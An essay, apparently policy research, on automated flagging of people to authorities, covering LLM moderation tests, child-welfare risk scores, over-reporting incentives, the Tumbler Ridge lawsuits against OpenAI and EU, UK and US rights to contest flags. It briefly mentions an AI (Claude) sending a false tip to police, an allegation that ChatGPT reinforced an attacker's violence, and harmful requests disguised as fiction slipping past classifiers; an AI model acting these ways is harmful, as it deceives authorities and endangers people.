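A language model can read a whole conversation in seconds, so a company might use one to sort jokes from threats before a person looks. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, tested four models on this kind of distinction, asking each to apply one criterion at a time, such as whether the wording was offensive or whether the writer had a harmful purpose. The models tended to flag joking or quoted language as unsafe and to miss hostile intent that the writer only implied.

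Good results on an ordinary benchmark can hide this weakness. In a set of real conversations between users and chatbots, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 99% of the messages originally labelled unsafe for any reason. When Zhang and colleagues asked only about harmful intent, it caught 16%, while GPT-5.2 caught 73%. The intent labels came from another AI model's scores and agreed with an existing human-labelled dataset only 75% of the time, so some of the apparent errors may be errors in the labels. Newer models may also do better.

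Fiction can lead a classifier to flag harmless text or miss harmful requests. In its error analysis of a small safety classifier, *GLiGuard* (2026) reports that most genuine false positives came from alarming words used without harmful intent, while the harmful requests it missed were mainly those wrapped in elaborate stories. A company that sets its software to ignore fiction will avoid flagging novelists, but it will also miss people who have learned to disguise harmful requests as fiction.

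All of these tests measure agreement with a label, and nobody tracked what the writers later did. People also disagree about the labels. *Uncovering Hidden Violent Tendencies in LLMs* (2025) notes frequent disagreement over what counts as violent content, and OpenAI's staff disagreed about the Tumbler Ridge account after reading the same conversations.

### Why a second reader may add little

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's recommendation despite available evidence that it is wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, distinguish errors of omission, where people overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it, from errors of commission, where they act on a mistaken flag and disregard signs that contradict it. Earlier studies found that complex tasks and time pressure make people rely on the system more, while having to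 answer for their decisions makes them rely on it less. Some people instead ignore a useful system after seeing it make mistakes, which is called algorithm aversion.

A reviewer with no automation bias can still repeat the software's mistake if both judge the same few lines. Adding reviewers doesn't solve this, just as three reviews of a picture of an adult who looks 16 may all be wrong. Suppose a reviewer wrongly escalates 100 people, 80 of whom wrote something that looks like a real threat when the excerpt is read alone. Any number of further reviewers who see only the excerpt will escalate those 80 too. The earlier example, in which reviewers threw out 99 false flags in 100, is plausible only if they can see something the software didn't use.

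### A child welfare score in Pennsylvania

The best evidence that reviewers can correct software comes from Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh. When somebody phones the county's hotline to report suspected abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether to "screen in" the report, which means sending a social worker to investigate the family. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given the worker a score from 1 to 20 based on public records, including those on past welfare contact, criminal history and behavioural health.

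Two models produce the score. One estimates the chance that the authorities will remove a child from the home, and the other estimates the chance of another call about the child. The worker sees the highest result from either model for any child in the family. If any child scores 18 or more for removal, the case becomes a "mandatory screen-in", though the worker can still close it with a supervisor's approval.

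The process De-Arteaga and colleagues describe has no step where parents see the score or the records behind it. Parents learn of the investigation when the social worker visits, but they can't point out a wrong entry in a calculation they have never seen.

For some time, database queries returned zeros where they should have returned other values, so some families got a score that was too high or too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with what workers had done between August 2016 and December 2017. Most of the errors were small, but some were large enough to move a family across the mandatory threshold.

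Call workers were good at noticing danger that the score missed. Among families shown a score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. Social workers then opened a case for more than half of the families they investigated whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others. This suggests that the call workers had noticed real danger.

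The workers were worse at stopping false alarms. They screened in 66% of all cases marked as mandatory for investigation, and 57% of those that the correct score would not have marked. The difference is in the right direction but small. Except at the highest scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no comparably clear pattern of workers correcting overestimates.

The workers needed help with scores that were too high, and those are the errors that matter more to someone worried about undisclosed flags. This suggests that an appeal would add something that review doesn't, because parents have every reason to challenge a score that is too high and none to complain about one that is too low.

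### Overrides and racial gaps

*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) summarises a 2022 study by Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, which found that the tool's predicted decisions were racially biased and that workers reduced the bias by overriding mistakes. A smaller racial disparity doesn't prove that decisions became more accurate, because random overrides would also reduce it. But the evidence from the miscalculated scores suggests that these workers' overrides were not random.

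*Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment, found that giving child protection workers access to a risk score reduced racial gaps in investigations of low-risk children. This is compatible with Cheng and colleagues' finding, because they compared workers who had a score with the score alone, while the experiment compared workers who had a score with workers who had none. A person and a score can each correct some of the other's bias. In Allegheny itself, De-Arteaga and colleagues found that introducing the tool did not significantly change the racial gap.

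### When review helps

Allegheny's workers could check the caller's account and the county's records themselves, so they could see the true history even when the calculation used false zeros. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think both facts contributed to the good results, although their study could not test this. New staff who have always had a score may be less willing to disagree with it.

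A company could recreate some of these conditions by having its reviewers read the full conversation and the user's earlier ones, then write down their own judgement before seeing the software's score. At 20 minutes each, reviewing the 100,000 flags in the invented chatbot example would take about 33,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for 20 people. A company with hundreds of millions of users could afford that. The loss of privacy is a bigger drawback, because the company would read and store more of innocent people's conversations. Stored records can also be exposed, as when Vancouver's school district accidentally gave reporters almost 3,500 unredacted student documents that Gaggle had saved.

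Reviewers also need to be able to dismiss a flag as easily as pass it on. Allegheny required a supervisor's approval to close a high-scoring case but not to investigate it. That may be right when a child could be in danger, but it encourages workers to send doubtful cases for investigation. For police referrals, where a mistake can end in an armed search, a company could require a second opinion and written reasons whether the reviewer dismisses the flag or refers it.

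Even with plenty of time, a reviewer can't hear the tone in which someone typed a sentence. *Public Schools' Eye of Sauron* (Dunn, 2026) describes an Arizona boy who, while drafting an email about a bad grade, typed a joke about shooting up his school, read it aloud to his mother and deleted it. The monitoring software captured it anyway, and the principal phoned within an hour. His mother, who had heard him read it, explained that he was joking. The school suspended him, his family's appeals failed, and they sued. The school had a witness's account of the context before it decided, so it needed a rule that let an explanation change the outcome.

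## Do penalties for missed cases produce too many reports?

Reviewers have little reason to dismiss a doubtful flag if a miss can cost their employer millions and a false report costs it almost nothing. US law on child abuse material creates this kind of imbalance. According to Van Dort's *Closing the Reporting Gap*, an online service that knows about such material and fails to report it faces a fine of up to $850,000, or $600,000 if it has fewer than 100 million monthly users, with higher fines for repeat violations.

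Banks face much larger penalties. TD Bank had to pay about $3 billion in 2024, partly for wilfully failing to report suspicious activity in transactions worth $1.5 billion, according to Law360's *With Precautions, AI Can Help With Suspicious Activity Filings*. An expert quoted by Thomson Reuters has never heard of a regulator punishing a bank for filing too many reports. American financial firms filed more than 4.1 million suspicious activity reports in 2025, about 8% more than the year before, according to Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026).

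Safe harbours, which protect banks from being sued over their reports, add to the imbalance. This protection is useful because a bank that feared a lawsuit from every customer it wrongly suspected might not report real criminals. But it also means that the main burden of a false report on the bank is the time spent writing it.

### The "crying wolf" model

The economist Takáts (2006) shows in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* how large fines can make reports useless. In the model, a bank can pay to monitor a transaction. It then sees either a strong or a weak sign of money laundering and decides whether to report the transaction. A short form can't convey everything the bank knows, so the authority learns only whether the bank filed a report, and uses that to decide how hard to investigate. If the authority proves laundering in a transaction the bank did not report, it fines the bank, but there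 is no penalty for reporting an innocent customer.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 of 10,000 transactions are laundering and that monitoring gives the right sign 90% of the time. The bank then sees a strong sign in 90 of the laundering transactions and 990 of the honest ones. It sees a weak sign in the other 10 and 8,910. Each report costs $100 to prepare, and the authority uncovers one in ten cases of unreported laundering. Reporting is the cheaper choice when

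chance of laundering × 0.1 × fine > $100

A strong sign means an 8.3% chance of laundering (90 ÷ 1,080), so the bank will report it if the fine is above $12,000. A weak sign means a 0.11% chance (10 ÷ 8,920), so the bank will report it only if the fine is above $892,000.

| Fine | What the bank reports | Reports | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below $12,000 | Nothing | 0 | none to measure |
| $12,000 to $892,000 | Strong signs | 1,080 | 8.3% |
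| Above $892,000 | Everything | 10,000 | 1% |

With the highest fines, a report tells the authority nothing, because one transaction in a hundred was laundering to begin with. Takáts shows that prosecutions then fall back to the level they would have without any reports, while the bank still pays for the monitoring and the paperwork. (The table leaves out the cost of monitoring, which would raise the $12,000 somewhat.)

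In the model, fines should go down when the crime becomes more harmful, because the authority will then investigate unreported transactions harder, which already makes a miss riskier for the bank. If it uncovered half of unreported laundering instead of a tenth, the bank would start reporting everything at a fine of $178,400. Cheaper paperwork also makes over-reporting worse. If a language model cut the cost of a report to $10, the fine at which the bank starts reporting everything would fall from $892,000 to $89,200. Takáts therefore suggests either lowering the fines or charging banks a fee for each report, which the government could pay back to the industry as a whole.

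Takáts mentions that a bank falsely reported Bob Dole, the former presidential candidate, for money laundering. But the model includes only the costs of monitoring, reporting and investigating, not the harm to people who are falsely reported. Adding that harm would lower the ideal number of reports. On the other hand, the authority in the model can't tell a strong report from a weak one. If reports stated honestly how good the evidence was, investigators could leave the weak ones until last, and extra reports would hinder their work less.

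### Have banks cried wolf?

Takáts's evidence comes from the United States. FinCEN, the American financial intelligence unit, raised its fines for reporting failures from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The number of reports from banks grew by about 20,000 a year in the late 1990s and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Yet money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. In 2005 FinCEN complained that banks increasingly seemed to be filing reports whether or not they found anything suspicious.

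This pattern fits the model but is far from proof of it. Prosecutions started to fall before FinCEN issued its first fines, although other penalties had been rising since 1996. Prosecutors may also have had other priorities after the attacks of September 2001.

Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, provide a better test. They compared Italian banks that supervisors inspected in 2012 and 2013 with similar banks that supervisors did not inspect. Inspected banks filed about 18% more reports afterwards, and the increase came mainly after inspections that led to disciplinary action. If fear of penalties had made the banks over-report, the extra reports should have been mostly weak. But the average inspected bank added about 1.6 reports per quarter that Italy's financial intelligence unit rated low and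 1.7 that it rated high. The version published in 2024, *Anti-money-laundering oversight and banks’ reporting of suspicious transactions*, also examines what investigators did with the reports and reaches the same conclusion.

The banks rated more of their reports as high-risk after an inspection, but the intelligence unit saw no significant change in the mix of high-risk and lower-risk reports. Gara and colleagues suggest that the banks either believed they were finding riskier transactions or wanted to look as if they were. An authority that relies on a company's own risk ratings should therefore check them.

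A second Italian study is less reassuring. *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?* (dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022) examines a 2009 reform that gave banks more discretion over what to report, and concludes that banks began to report on weaker evidence. The intelligence unit dismissed 7.5% of the money laundering reports it analysed in 2008 and 20.7% in 2009, but only 4% in 2011. The paper attributes the later fall to the unit's new computer system, not to better reports. That may be right, but it would make the dismissal rate a poor measure of how often banks are wrong, since the rate would have fallen by four-fifths without any improvement in the reports.

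The two studies may be consistent with each other and with Takáts, whose model predicts that pressure improves reporting up to a point. Italian banks in 2012 may not have reached that point. A comparison cited by dalla Pellegrina and colleagues found that a similar reform led to fewer and better reports in the Netherlands, but more and worse ones in the United States. Gara and colleagues describe Dutch supervisors as relying more on educating banks, and American supervisors as relying more on harsh sanctions.

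### The therapist's duty

Nobody fines an AI company for failing to report a planned attack, but courts may soon decide whether victims can sue it. The main precedent is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*. A patient told a university psychologist that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. At the psychologist's request, campus police briefly detained him, but they released him because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and the patient killed her.

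In 1974 the California Supreme Court ruled that therapists must warn people whom their patients foreseeably endanger. In 1976 it replaced this duty to warn with a broader duty to "use reasonable care to protect the intended victim", as *Status of the Psychiatric Duty to Protect, Circa 2006* recounts. Depending on the case, a therapist can meet this duty by warning the victim, sending the patient to hospital or notifying the authorities. California later limited the liability of therapists who both try to warn the victim and tell the local police, according to *Management of Threats of Violence Under California's Duty-to-Protect Statute*.

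A therapist has met the patient, can ask what a remark meant and can offer more treatment. A company reviewer has only a transcript, and often no named victim to warn. The company also screens far more people, so the same rule would produce many more false positives.

### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

On 21 September 2026, British Columbia and a local school board sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a federal court in California over the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, counts this as the 38th such case there, after seven by families in April and thirty more in early September. The early September suits came from teachers, students and a principal who were at the school, and allege that OpenAI made a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*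 (2026).

British Columbia makes eight claims in its complaint against OpenAI. The first, which relies on Tarasoff, is that OpenAI was negligent because its leaders refused to tell the police when its reviewers recommended it. The province also claims that OpenAI publicly undertook to detect and refer threats but did so carelessly, and that it was wrong to supply ChatGPT again to someone it had already banned. The province wants OpenAI to pay for policing, health care and a replacement school, among other costs.

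OpenAI says the conversations fell short of its internal standard for a referral. The South Korean lawyer 정 (2026) points out in *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데* that the court could still find the standard itself too high. The plaintiffs would also have to show that a report would have prevented the attack. No court had yet applied a Tarasoff duty to an AI company when British Columbia sued.

In September OpenAI filed dozens of motions to dismiss the cases, arguing that they should be heard in British Columbia (Weichel 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). In November it added that "conversations with AI" deserve the same free-speech protection as books and video games (McIntyre 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). That argument seems more relevant to claims about what ChatGPT wrote than to the claim that OpenAI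 should have called the police.

OpenAI also asked the judge to keep the attacker's chats sealed. In early December a judge ordered their release, according to iNFOnews.ca's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The order concerns access to the records, not whether OpenAI had a duty to report. Publication should let outsiders assess how strong the warning signs were, which they can rarely do when a flag is dismissed.

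If the plaintiffs win, companies could have a strong incentive to over-report. Suppose the company in the invented chatbot example expects every missed attack to cost it $50 million in damages, while a referral costs $500 in staff time. Referring a user then saves money on average whenever the chance of an attack is above about 0.001%. Among the some 99,000 flagged people its reviewers dismiss, 18 are planners, or about 0.018%, so the company would save money by referring them all. The police would then receive about 100,000 reports that include 90 planners, instead of about 1,070 that include 72.

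Federal law currently limits over-reporting, because a company may volunteer a user's messages only if it honestly believes there is an emergency. A company that reported too many of its customers would also lose customers. A new law that made reporting compulsory could remove the legal limit.

### What people stop saying

A duty to warn can also prevent fewer attacks than it seems to, if dangerous people respond by keeping quiet. American states adopted different duty-to-warn laws for therapists at different times, so Edwards (2014) used a fixed-effects model, which in effect compares the change in homicide rates in states that adopted a law with the change elsewhere over the same period. *Doing Their Duty* concludes that mandatory laws increased homicides. The proposed explanation is that some patients avoided treatment that would have stopped them from becoming violent.

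The explanation is plausible but uncertain. A state may pass such a law because violence is already rising, which would make the law look harmful even if it had no effect. The effect on patients would also have to be large to show up in a state's homicide total. If people who would otherwise be in treatment commit 5% of homicides, for example, their homicides would have to rise by 20% to increase the total by 1%.

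The effect of scaring users away from chatbots is even less clear. Some might lose a conversation that would have calmed them down. But the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced the attacker's violent thinking, and if it does that to others, scaring them away could prevent attacks. Users could also switch to a model they run on their own computers, where no company can see what they write.

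### The case for penalties

Companies that face no penalty may report too little. A company that reports its customers risks losing them, while the victims of an attack usually have no connection to the company. Van Dort notes that OpenAI's silence about Tumbler Ridge broke no Canadian law and would have broken no American law.

Gara and colleagues' results support this argument. About half of the extra reports that Italian banks made because of inspections had a high rating, so the banks had been failing to report useful suspicions even though the law already required them to. Voluntary reporters might well hold back more.

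Van Dort proposes a compulsory tipline for serious threats, modelled on the one for child abuse material. Companies would send in what their software flags, and experts would decide what to pass to the police. Van Dort adds that the EU's Digital Services Act already requires large platforms to tell the authorities about suspected threats to life. Sharma reports that British Columbia's attorney general has proposed changing Canada's Criminal Code to make people answerable for what AI does.

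A tipline would take the decision away from companies that worry about lawsuits, and its experts could dismiss mistakes before police visited anyone. But companies would share many more private conversations with outsiders. In the invented example, they would share those of about 100,000 people.

Penalties can also discourage companies from looking. 정 notes that, paradoxically, a company that screens conversations may be more liable than one that never looks. The American law on child abuse material has a similar weakness, because it does not require companies to search. A company could respond to penalties by flagging fewer users and reporting more of those it flags. The banks in Takáts's model can't avoid penalties this way, because the authority can fine them for laundering they never looked for.

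### Telling over-reporting from caution

The precision of the extra reports a company sends after a penalty is more informative about over-reporting than its average precision, which may fall even when some of the weaker cases are worth reporting. Suppose a company sends 1,000 reports a year, of which 200 are real cases. After a large fine, it sends 1,500, of which 225 are real. Average precision falls from 20% to 15%, but only 25 of the 500 extra reports are real, or 5%.

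Whether 5% is good enough depends on the harm a false report does. In the earlier example, where a miss does 100 units of harm, the threshold was 3.8% if people could clear their names in three months and 37.9% if a mistake lasted five years. The extra reports would be justified caution in the first case, at least on average, and over-reporting in the second.

Whether the authority can handle the extra reports also matters. If it acts on fewer real cases after reports increase, the company is crying wolf in Takáts's sense, even if each extra report looked reasonable by itself. OpenAI's 200 or so referrals in a quarter are probably too few to overwhelm the police forces that receive them, but they could still include many that were not worth the harm to the people reported. To find out, OpenAI could count the referrals that only its looser criteria allow and compare their outcomes with those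 of referrals that its old criteria would also have allowed.

Takáts's reporting fee would not work well against very large damages. In the $50 million example, raising the company's threshold to even 1% would require a fee of about $500,000 per referral, which no government is likely to charge for calling the police. Lawmakers could instead protect a company from liability for a missed case if its reviewers followed a published standard and recorded their reasons at the time. This would give reviewers a reason to think carefully before calling the police, whereas California's protection for therapists covers those who warn, which gives a therapist in doubt a reason to call.

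## What does the law let a flagged person learn and challenge?

Safe harbours protect whoever makes a report, but the protection for the person reported depends partly on who holds the flag. In the EU, companies, welfare offices and asylum authorities generally work under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), while the police work under a separate directive that makes secrecy easier. When a company refers a user to the police, the company's copy of the flag stays under the GDPR and the police's copy falls under the directive.

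### A copy of the data

Article 15 of the GDPR lets people ask an organisation whether it holds data about them and get a copy. They don't have to give a reason or wait for a decision. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's highest court, the CJEU, treated a credit profile that a company had calculated as something its subject could ask to see. By the same reasoning, a user could ask to see a risk score or a reviewer's note.

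Article 23 lets governments restrict this right by law for purposes such as detecting crime or protecting the tax and benefits systems. A restriction must be necessary and proportionate, and the law behind it must include safeguards against abuse. People also have a right to know about the restriction, unless telling them would defeat its purpose. It usually would during a secret investigation, so an organisation can leave the flag out of its reply. The person then can't tell whether the reply is complete, or whether any omission is lawful. The Dutch tax authority's silence about its FSV blacklist, for example, was unlawful.

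People have a right to a copy of a flag about them as soon as somebody stores it. But they have to think to ask for it, and a valid restriction can prevent them from getting anything until the investigation is over.

### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR goes further and bans, in principle, decisions that software makes alone if they have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. It allows exceptions where the decision is necessary for a contract, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises it. In the first two cases, the organisation must at least let the person ask for a human to step in, give their view and contest the decision. In the third, the law itself must contain suitable safeguards.

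Organisations that have a person check each flag can argue that Article 22 doesn't apply, but a CJEU ruling (2023) weakens that argument if the check is a formality. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that somebody will repay a loan and passes it to banks, which decide whether to lend. The court ruled that calculating the score was itself a decision, because a bank refused the loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would owe applicants no explanation, and the bank couldn't give one because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score.

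A similar gap can exist between any system that produces flags and the officials who act on them. On the day of the ruling, Hamburg's data protection regulator noted that organisations often use AI to prepare decisions in much the same way, according to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*.

The ruling's reach depends on how closely officials follow the score. Suppose a fraud unit suspends payments in 97 of every 100 cases that its software flags. The software is then effectively making the decision, and the unit would struggle to argue otherwise. If officials dismissed a third of the flags, as call workers in Allegheny County did with cases marked for mandatory investigation, the unit could argue much more convincingly that its staff decide. An agency that publicises how often its staff agree with the software is therefore also supplying evidence that the software decides. Few agencies publish that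 figure, though, so a claimant would struggle to prove it.

Article 22 also requires that the effect on the person be significant. The Dutch tax authority's automatic refusals of payment plans would surely qualify, but a bank alert that an analyst closes the same afternoon would not. It is less clear whether opening an investigation is enough. OpenAI's police referrals probably fall outside Article 22 because staff read the conversations and can dismiss a flag.

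A person's right to contest a decision normally begins when they face a consequence. Since the SCHUFA ruling, it can begin earlier, at escalation, when an organisation passes on a score that the recipient almost always follows.

### An explanation

The Dun & Bradstreet case began when a phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's software had rated her a poor credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", but the information it sent her suggested that her credit was good.

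The CJEU ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied", clear enough for her to understand which of her data the software had used and how. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough, because neither is concise or easy to understand. The judges suggested that it could be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result.

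An explanation like that lets an honest person see at once that the software has the wrong address or has counted a birthday present as income, but it is just as useful to a cheat. For example, telling a couple that four more shared flights would have got them through the British sham marriage triage would help a gang as much as a genuine couple. Governments can restrict explanations under Article 23 for this reason, but they have to justify doing so.

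Commercial secrecy is a weaker reason for withholding an explanation. A company that considers the explanation a trade secret must show the material to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Under the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a country can't generally deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake. A vendor that sells scoring software to a welfare office could not cite trade secrecy to keep its method from a judge.

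Enforcing the right can take years. An Austrian court found in the woman's favour in October 2019, but Dun & Bradstreet told her nothing more, and the city of Vienna refused to enforce the judgment. The CJEU ruled 64 months after the Austrian court, which is longer than the 60 months used in the earlier invented example for a mistake that nobody corrects.

People are entitled to this explanation only for automated decisions, so, like the right to contest those decisions, the entitlement usually begins when a flag has consequences. Someone whose flag has had no effect so far can ask for a copy of their data but not for this kind of explanation.

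### A check by the regulator

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/680* (2016) governs data that the police and other authorities use to prevent, investigate and prosecute crime. It gives people a right to ask for their data, but lets countries restrict that right to protect investigations, public security or other people. They can do so only "to the extent that, and for as long as" the restriction is necessary and proportionate, so in principle it should end when the reason for it does. The police normally have to explain a refusal in writing. They can omit the explanation if it would reveal the investigation, but they must record their reasons and make them available to the regulator.

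If the police withhold data from a person, that person can ask the regulator to check it on their behalf. The regulator only has to tell them that it has carried out the necessary checks and that the person can go to court.

The CJEU's *Ligue des droits humains* (2023) shows how little someone can learn from that reply. In 2016 a Belgian man who worked part-time for a charity needed security clearance to help set up and take down installations at an event in Brussels. The authorities refused because he had taken part in ten demonstrations since 2007. In February 2020 his lawyer asked the police data regulator for access to his file. The regulator answered four and a half months later that it had checked his data and that, "if necessary", the data had been amended or erased. It said Belgian law did not allow it to add anything.

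He would have received the same answer whether the police had no file on him, a correct file, or a false file that the regulator had just deleted. The answer is therefore safe to send to a real suspect, but he couldn't tell from it whether his challenge had succeeded.

The CJEU ruled that the regulator's reply is a legally binding decision, so the person can challenge it. Its *Processing of personal data* (2023) explains that judges must be able to examine the regulator's reasons and evidence. Countries must also let the regulator tell the person more when no public interest prevents it.

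A regulator is better at finding wrong entries than missing context. It could confirm that a user typed a threat without learning that he was quoting a song. The user could supply that context, but only if he knew which sentence led to the flag. The Belgian man at least knew about the ten demonstrations because the refusal had mentioned them.

The directive is stricter once somebody finds a mistake. Police who correct or erase data must tell everyone they sent it to, and the recipients must correct their copies too. If the person disputes an entry and nobody can establish whether it is accurate, the police must restrict its use. Rules like these would have helped people when staff had copied their FSV entries to other files.

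A person can request this check once the flag has been escalated and the police hold the data, even if the police won't confirm that they do. It is the earliest of these rights that works while the flag is secret, but the person has to request it without knowing whether there is anything to check.

### Reasons for a ban but not for a report

*Article 18* of the EU's Digital Services Act applies to hosting services, which store what their users upload. A service must promptly inform the authorities if it learns of anything that makes it suspect a crime involving a threat to someone's life or safety, whether the crime has happened or is "likely to take place". It must also pass on all the relevant information it has. Suspicion is a lower threshold than OpenAI's "imminent and credible risk", and the article sets no probability for it.

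Authorities are still working out how to apply this duty. Germany's federal police, the BKA, describe their portal for the reports on a web page. The European Commission's *Factual Summary Report on the targeted consultation* (2026) covers a seven-week consultation intended to help national regulators supervise companies' compliance.

*All DSA Articles* summarises Article 17 as requiring hosting services to explain their content moderation decisions to the users affected. The explanation must include the facts behind a removal or suspension, whether software played a part, and how to seek redress. A report to the police isn't one of the restrictions that require an explanation, so a user whose account is suspended and reported will hear only about the suspension. If the service leaves the account open to avoid alerting the user, it doesn't have to explain anything to them.

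Social networks are clearly hosting services, but it is less certain that a private conversation with a chatbot counts as hosting. If it does, EU law requires AI companies to report some threats that American law only permits them to report. Their users would gain a right to be given reasons once they are banned, but no right to be told about the escalation.

### A notice that AI was used

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it lists as "high-risk", including many used in policing, migration, asylum and public benefits. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current text. Under Article 26(11), organisations that use a listed system to make or help make decisions about people must tell those people that they are subject to it. For law enforcement, the police directive's notice rules apply instead, and these let countries delay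 or omit the information.

Dealing with migration doesn't by itself entitle an asylum office to that exception. The German asylum office would probably have to tell applicants that software searches their interview transcripts for security-related information. But a sentence in a leaflet given to every applicant might be enough, and applicants wouldn't learn from it whether the software had flagged them.

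Article 86 adds a right to an explanation. A person significantly affected by a decision can ask what role a listed system played in it and what the main elements of the decision were. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it applies even when a human made the final decision, so it could help asylum seekers when officials relied on a dialect score. Other EU or national laws can restrict this right.

People outside government will have trouble finding out which systems exist. Systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a section of the EU's register open only to the Commission and certain national authorities. The judges in the SyRI case objected to a fraud system that outsiders couldn't check, and this register won't make police or border systems any easier for outsiders to check. It will at least help regulators. According to Freshfields, companies must also register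 systems they have judged not to be high-risk, a duty the Commission had tried to drop.

Most of this does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties for listed systems to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are covered only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An asylum seeker might therefore wait until 2030 for a notice about software that the German office already uses.

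Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes that duties the amendments don't address keep their original dates, so the right to an explanation in Article 86 appears to have applied since August 2026. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk are among those postponed. Until a court decides whether the right already applies, someone who relies on it can expect a dispute.

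Organisations may also delete records before anyone asks for them. They must keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months, but the average German asylum appeal took more than 14 months. If an applicant learns about an alert during the appeal, the log may no longer exist, unless another law required the office to keep it longer.

A chatbot company's own detector doesn't clearly belong to any category on the list, since the policing category covers systems used by the police or on their behalf. The credit-scoring category expressly excludes software that detects financial fraud. For systems on the list, people are due notice when an organisation uses the software on them, which is the flag stage, but they are due an explanation only once there is a consequence.

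### Britain after the 2025 reform

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and then loosened it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22, which banned automated decisions with some exceptions, with four articles that allow them with safeguards, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The change took effect on 5 February 2026 and isn't retroactive. The strict limits remain only for significant decisions that use "special category" data, such as health, ethnic origin or religion, according to Chambers and Partners' *Key provisions of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*.

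For other significant decisions, an organisation can let software decide alone if it tells the person about the decision and allows them to respond, contest it and ask for a human to intervene. The person has much the same formal remedies as before, but far more decisions can now be made initially without a human. Shared flights and age gaps, which are factors in the sham marriage triage, are not special category data. The safeguards for automated decisions don't apply if a person is meaningfully involved, just as Article 22 doesn't in the EU.

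The Act also makes flagging easier to justify. Wiggin's *Key provisions of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* describes a new legal basis for using personal data to detect crime or protect vulnerable people without first carrying out a "legitimate interests assessment". That assessment weighs the organisation's purpose against the interests of the people whose data it uses. It is roughly the cost formula in words, and a company that relies on the new basis can skip the half that counts the harm to those people.

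Organisations can still withhold requested data if disclosure would be likely to prejudice the detection of crime or immigration control. According to the ICO's *Statement on the commencement of the Data (Use and Access) Act (DUAA)* (2026), every organisation would also need a procedure for data protection complaints from 19 June 2026, but this helps only people who know they have something to complain about. People can ask for their data as soon as they are flagged, as in the EU, but they can contest an automated decision only once it has consequences for them.

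### What remains in the United States

The US Constitution forbids the government from depriving anyone of life, liberty or property without due process. It doesn't bind private companies unless they are in effect acting for the government, a limit known as the state action doctrine. A company that decides on its own to report a user to the police owes that user no hearing under the Constitution, before or after the report.

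Due process can help people a great deal once a government agency takes something from them, and it helped those whom Michigan's MiDAS system accused of fraud. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court told judges to weigh the person's interest, the risk of a mistake and how much another safeguard would reduce it, and the burden on the government. This resembles the reasoning behind the cost formula, because judges must compare the harm an appeal would prevent with the burden of providing one.

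But a flag alone might not count as depriving anyone of liberty or property. In *Paul v. Davis* (1976), Louisville police had given shopkeepers a flyer naming Edward Davis as an "active shoplifter", although no court had convicted him. The Supreme Court ruled that damage to his reputation was not enough for a due process claim. A secret note in a police database is less public than that flyer, so it is unlikely to be enough either.

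People can ask federal agencies for records under the Freedom of Information Act. An agency may refuse if releasing law enforcement records could interfere with a case or reveal a confidential source, which can include a company that sent a tip in confidence. The Act doesn't cover companies' own files, although California and some other states let residents ask a business for the data it holds about them.

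A criminal charge brings much stronger rights. Under *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), prosecutors must disclose important evidence that helps the defence. They generally don't have to search a company's files for evidence that the authorities never received, such as a low confidence score or the chatbot's side of the conversation. The defence may need a subpoena to get it. People whom the police investigate but never charge don't get these rights.

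They could instead sue the company for defamation, but that requires a false statement. A company that accurately forwards a user's own words hasn't made one, and its view that the words are worrying is probably an opinion. Many states also protect people who report a suspected crime honestly but mistakenly. Claude's fake tip to the Philadelphia police contained a plainly false statement, but it didn't name anyone who could have sued. The deadline to sue is often only a year or two and can run from the date of the statement, so a person who was never told about the report could easily miss it.

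An American flagged by a company can therefore do very little at the flag or escalation stage. They gain the right to see and answer the evidence only at the consequence stage, and only if the government imposes the consequence.

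## How can a flag be challenged when the person cannot be told?

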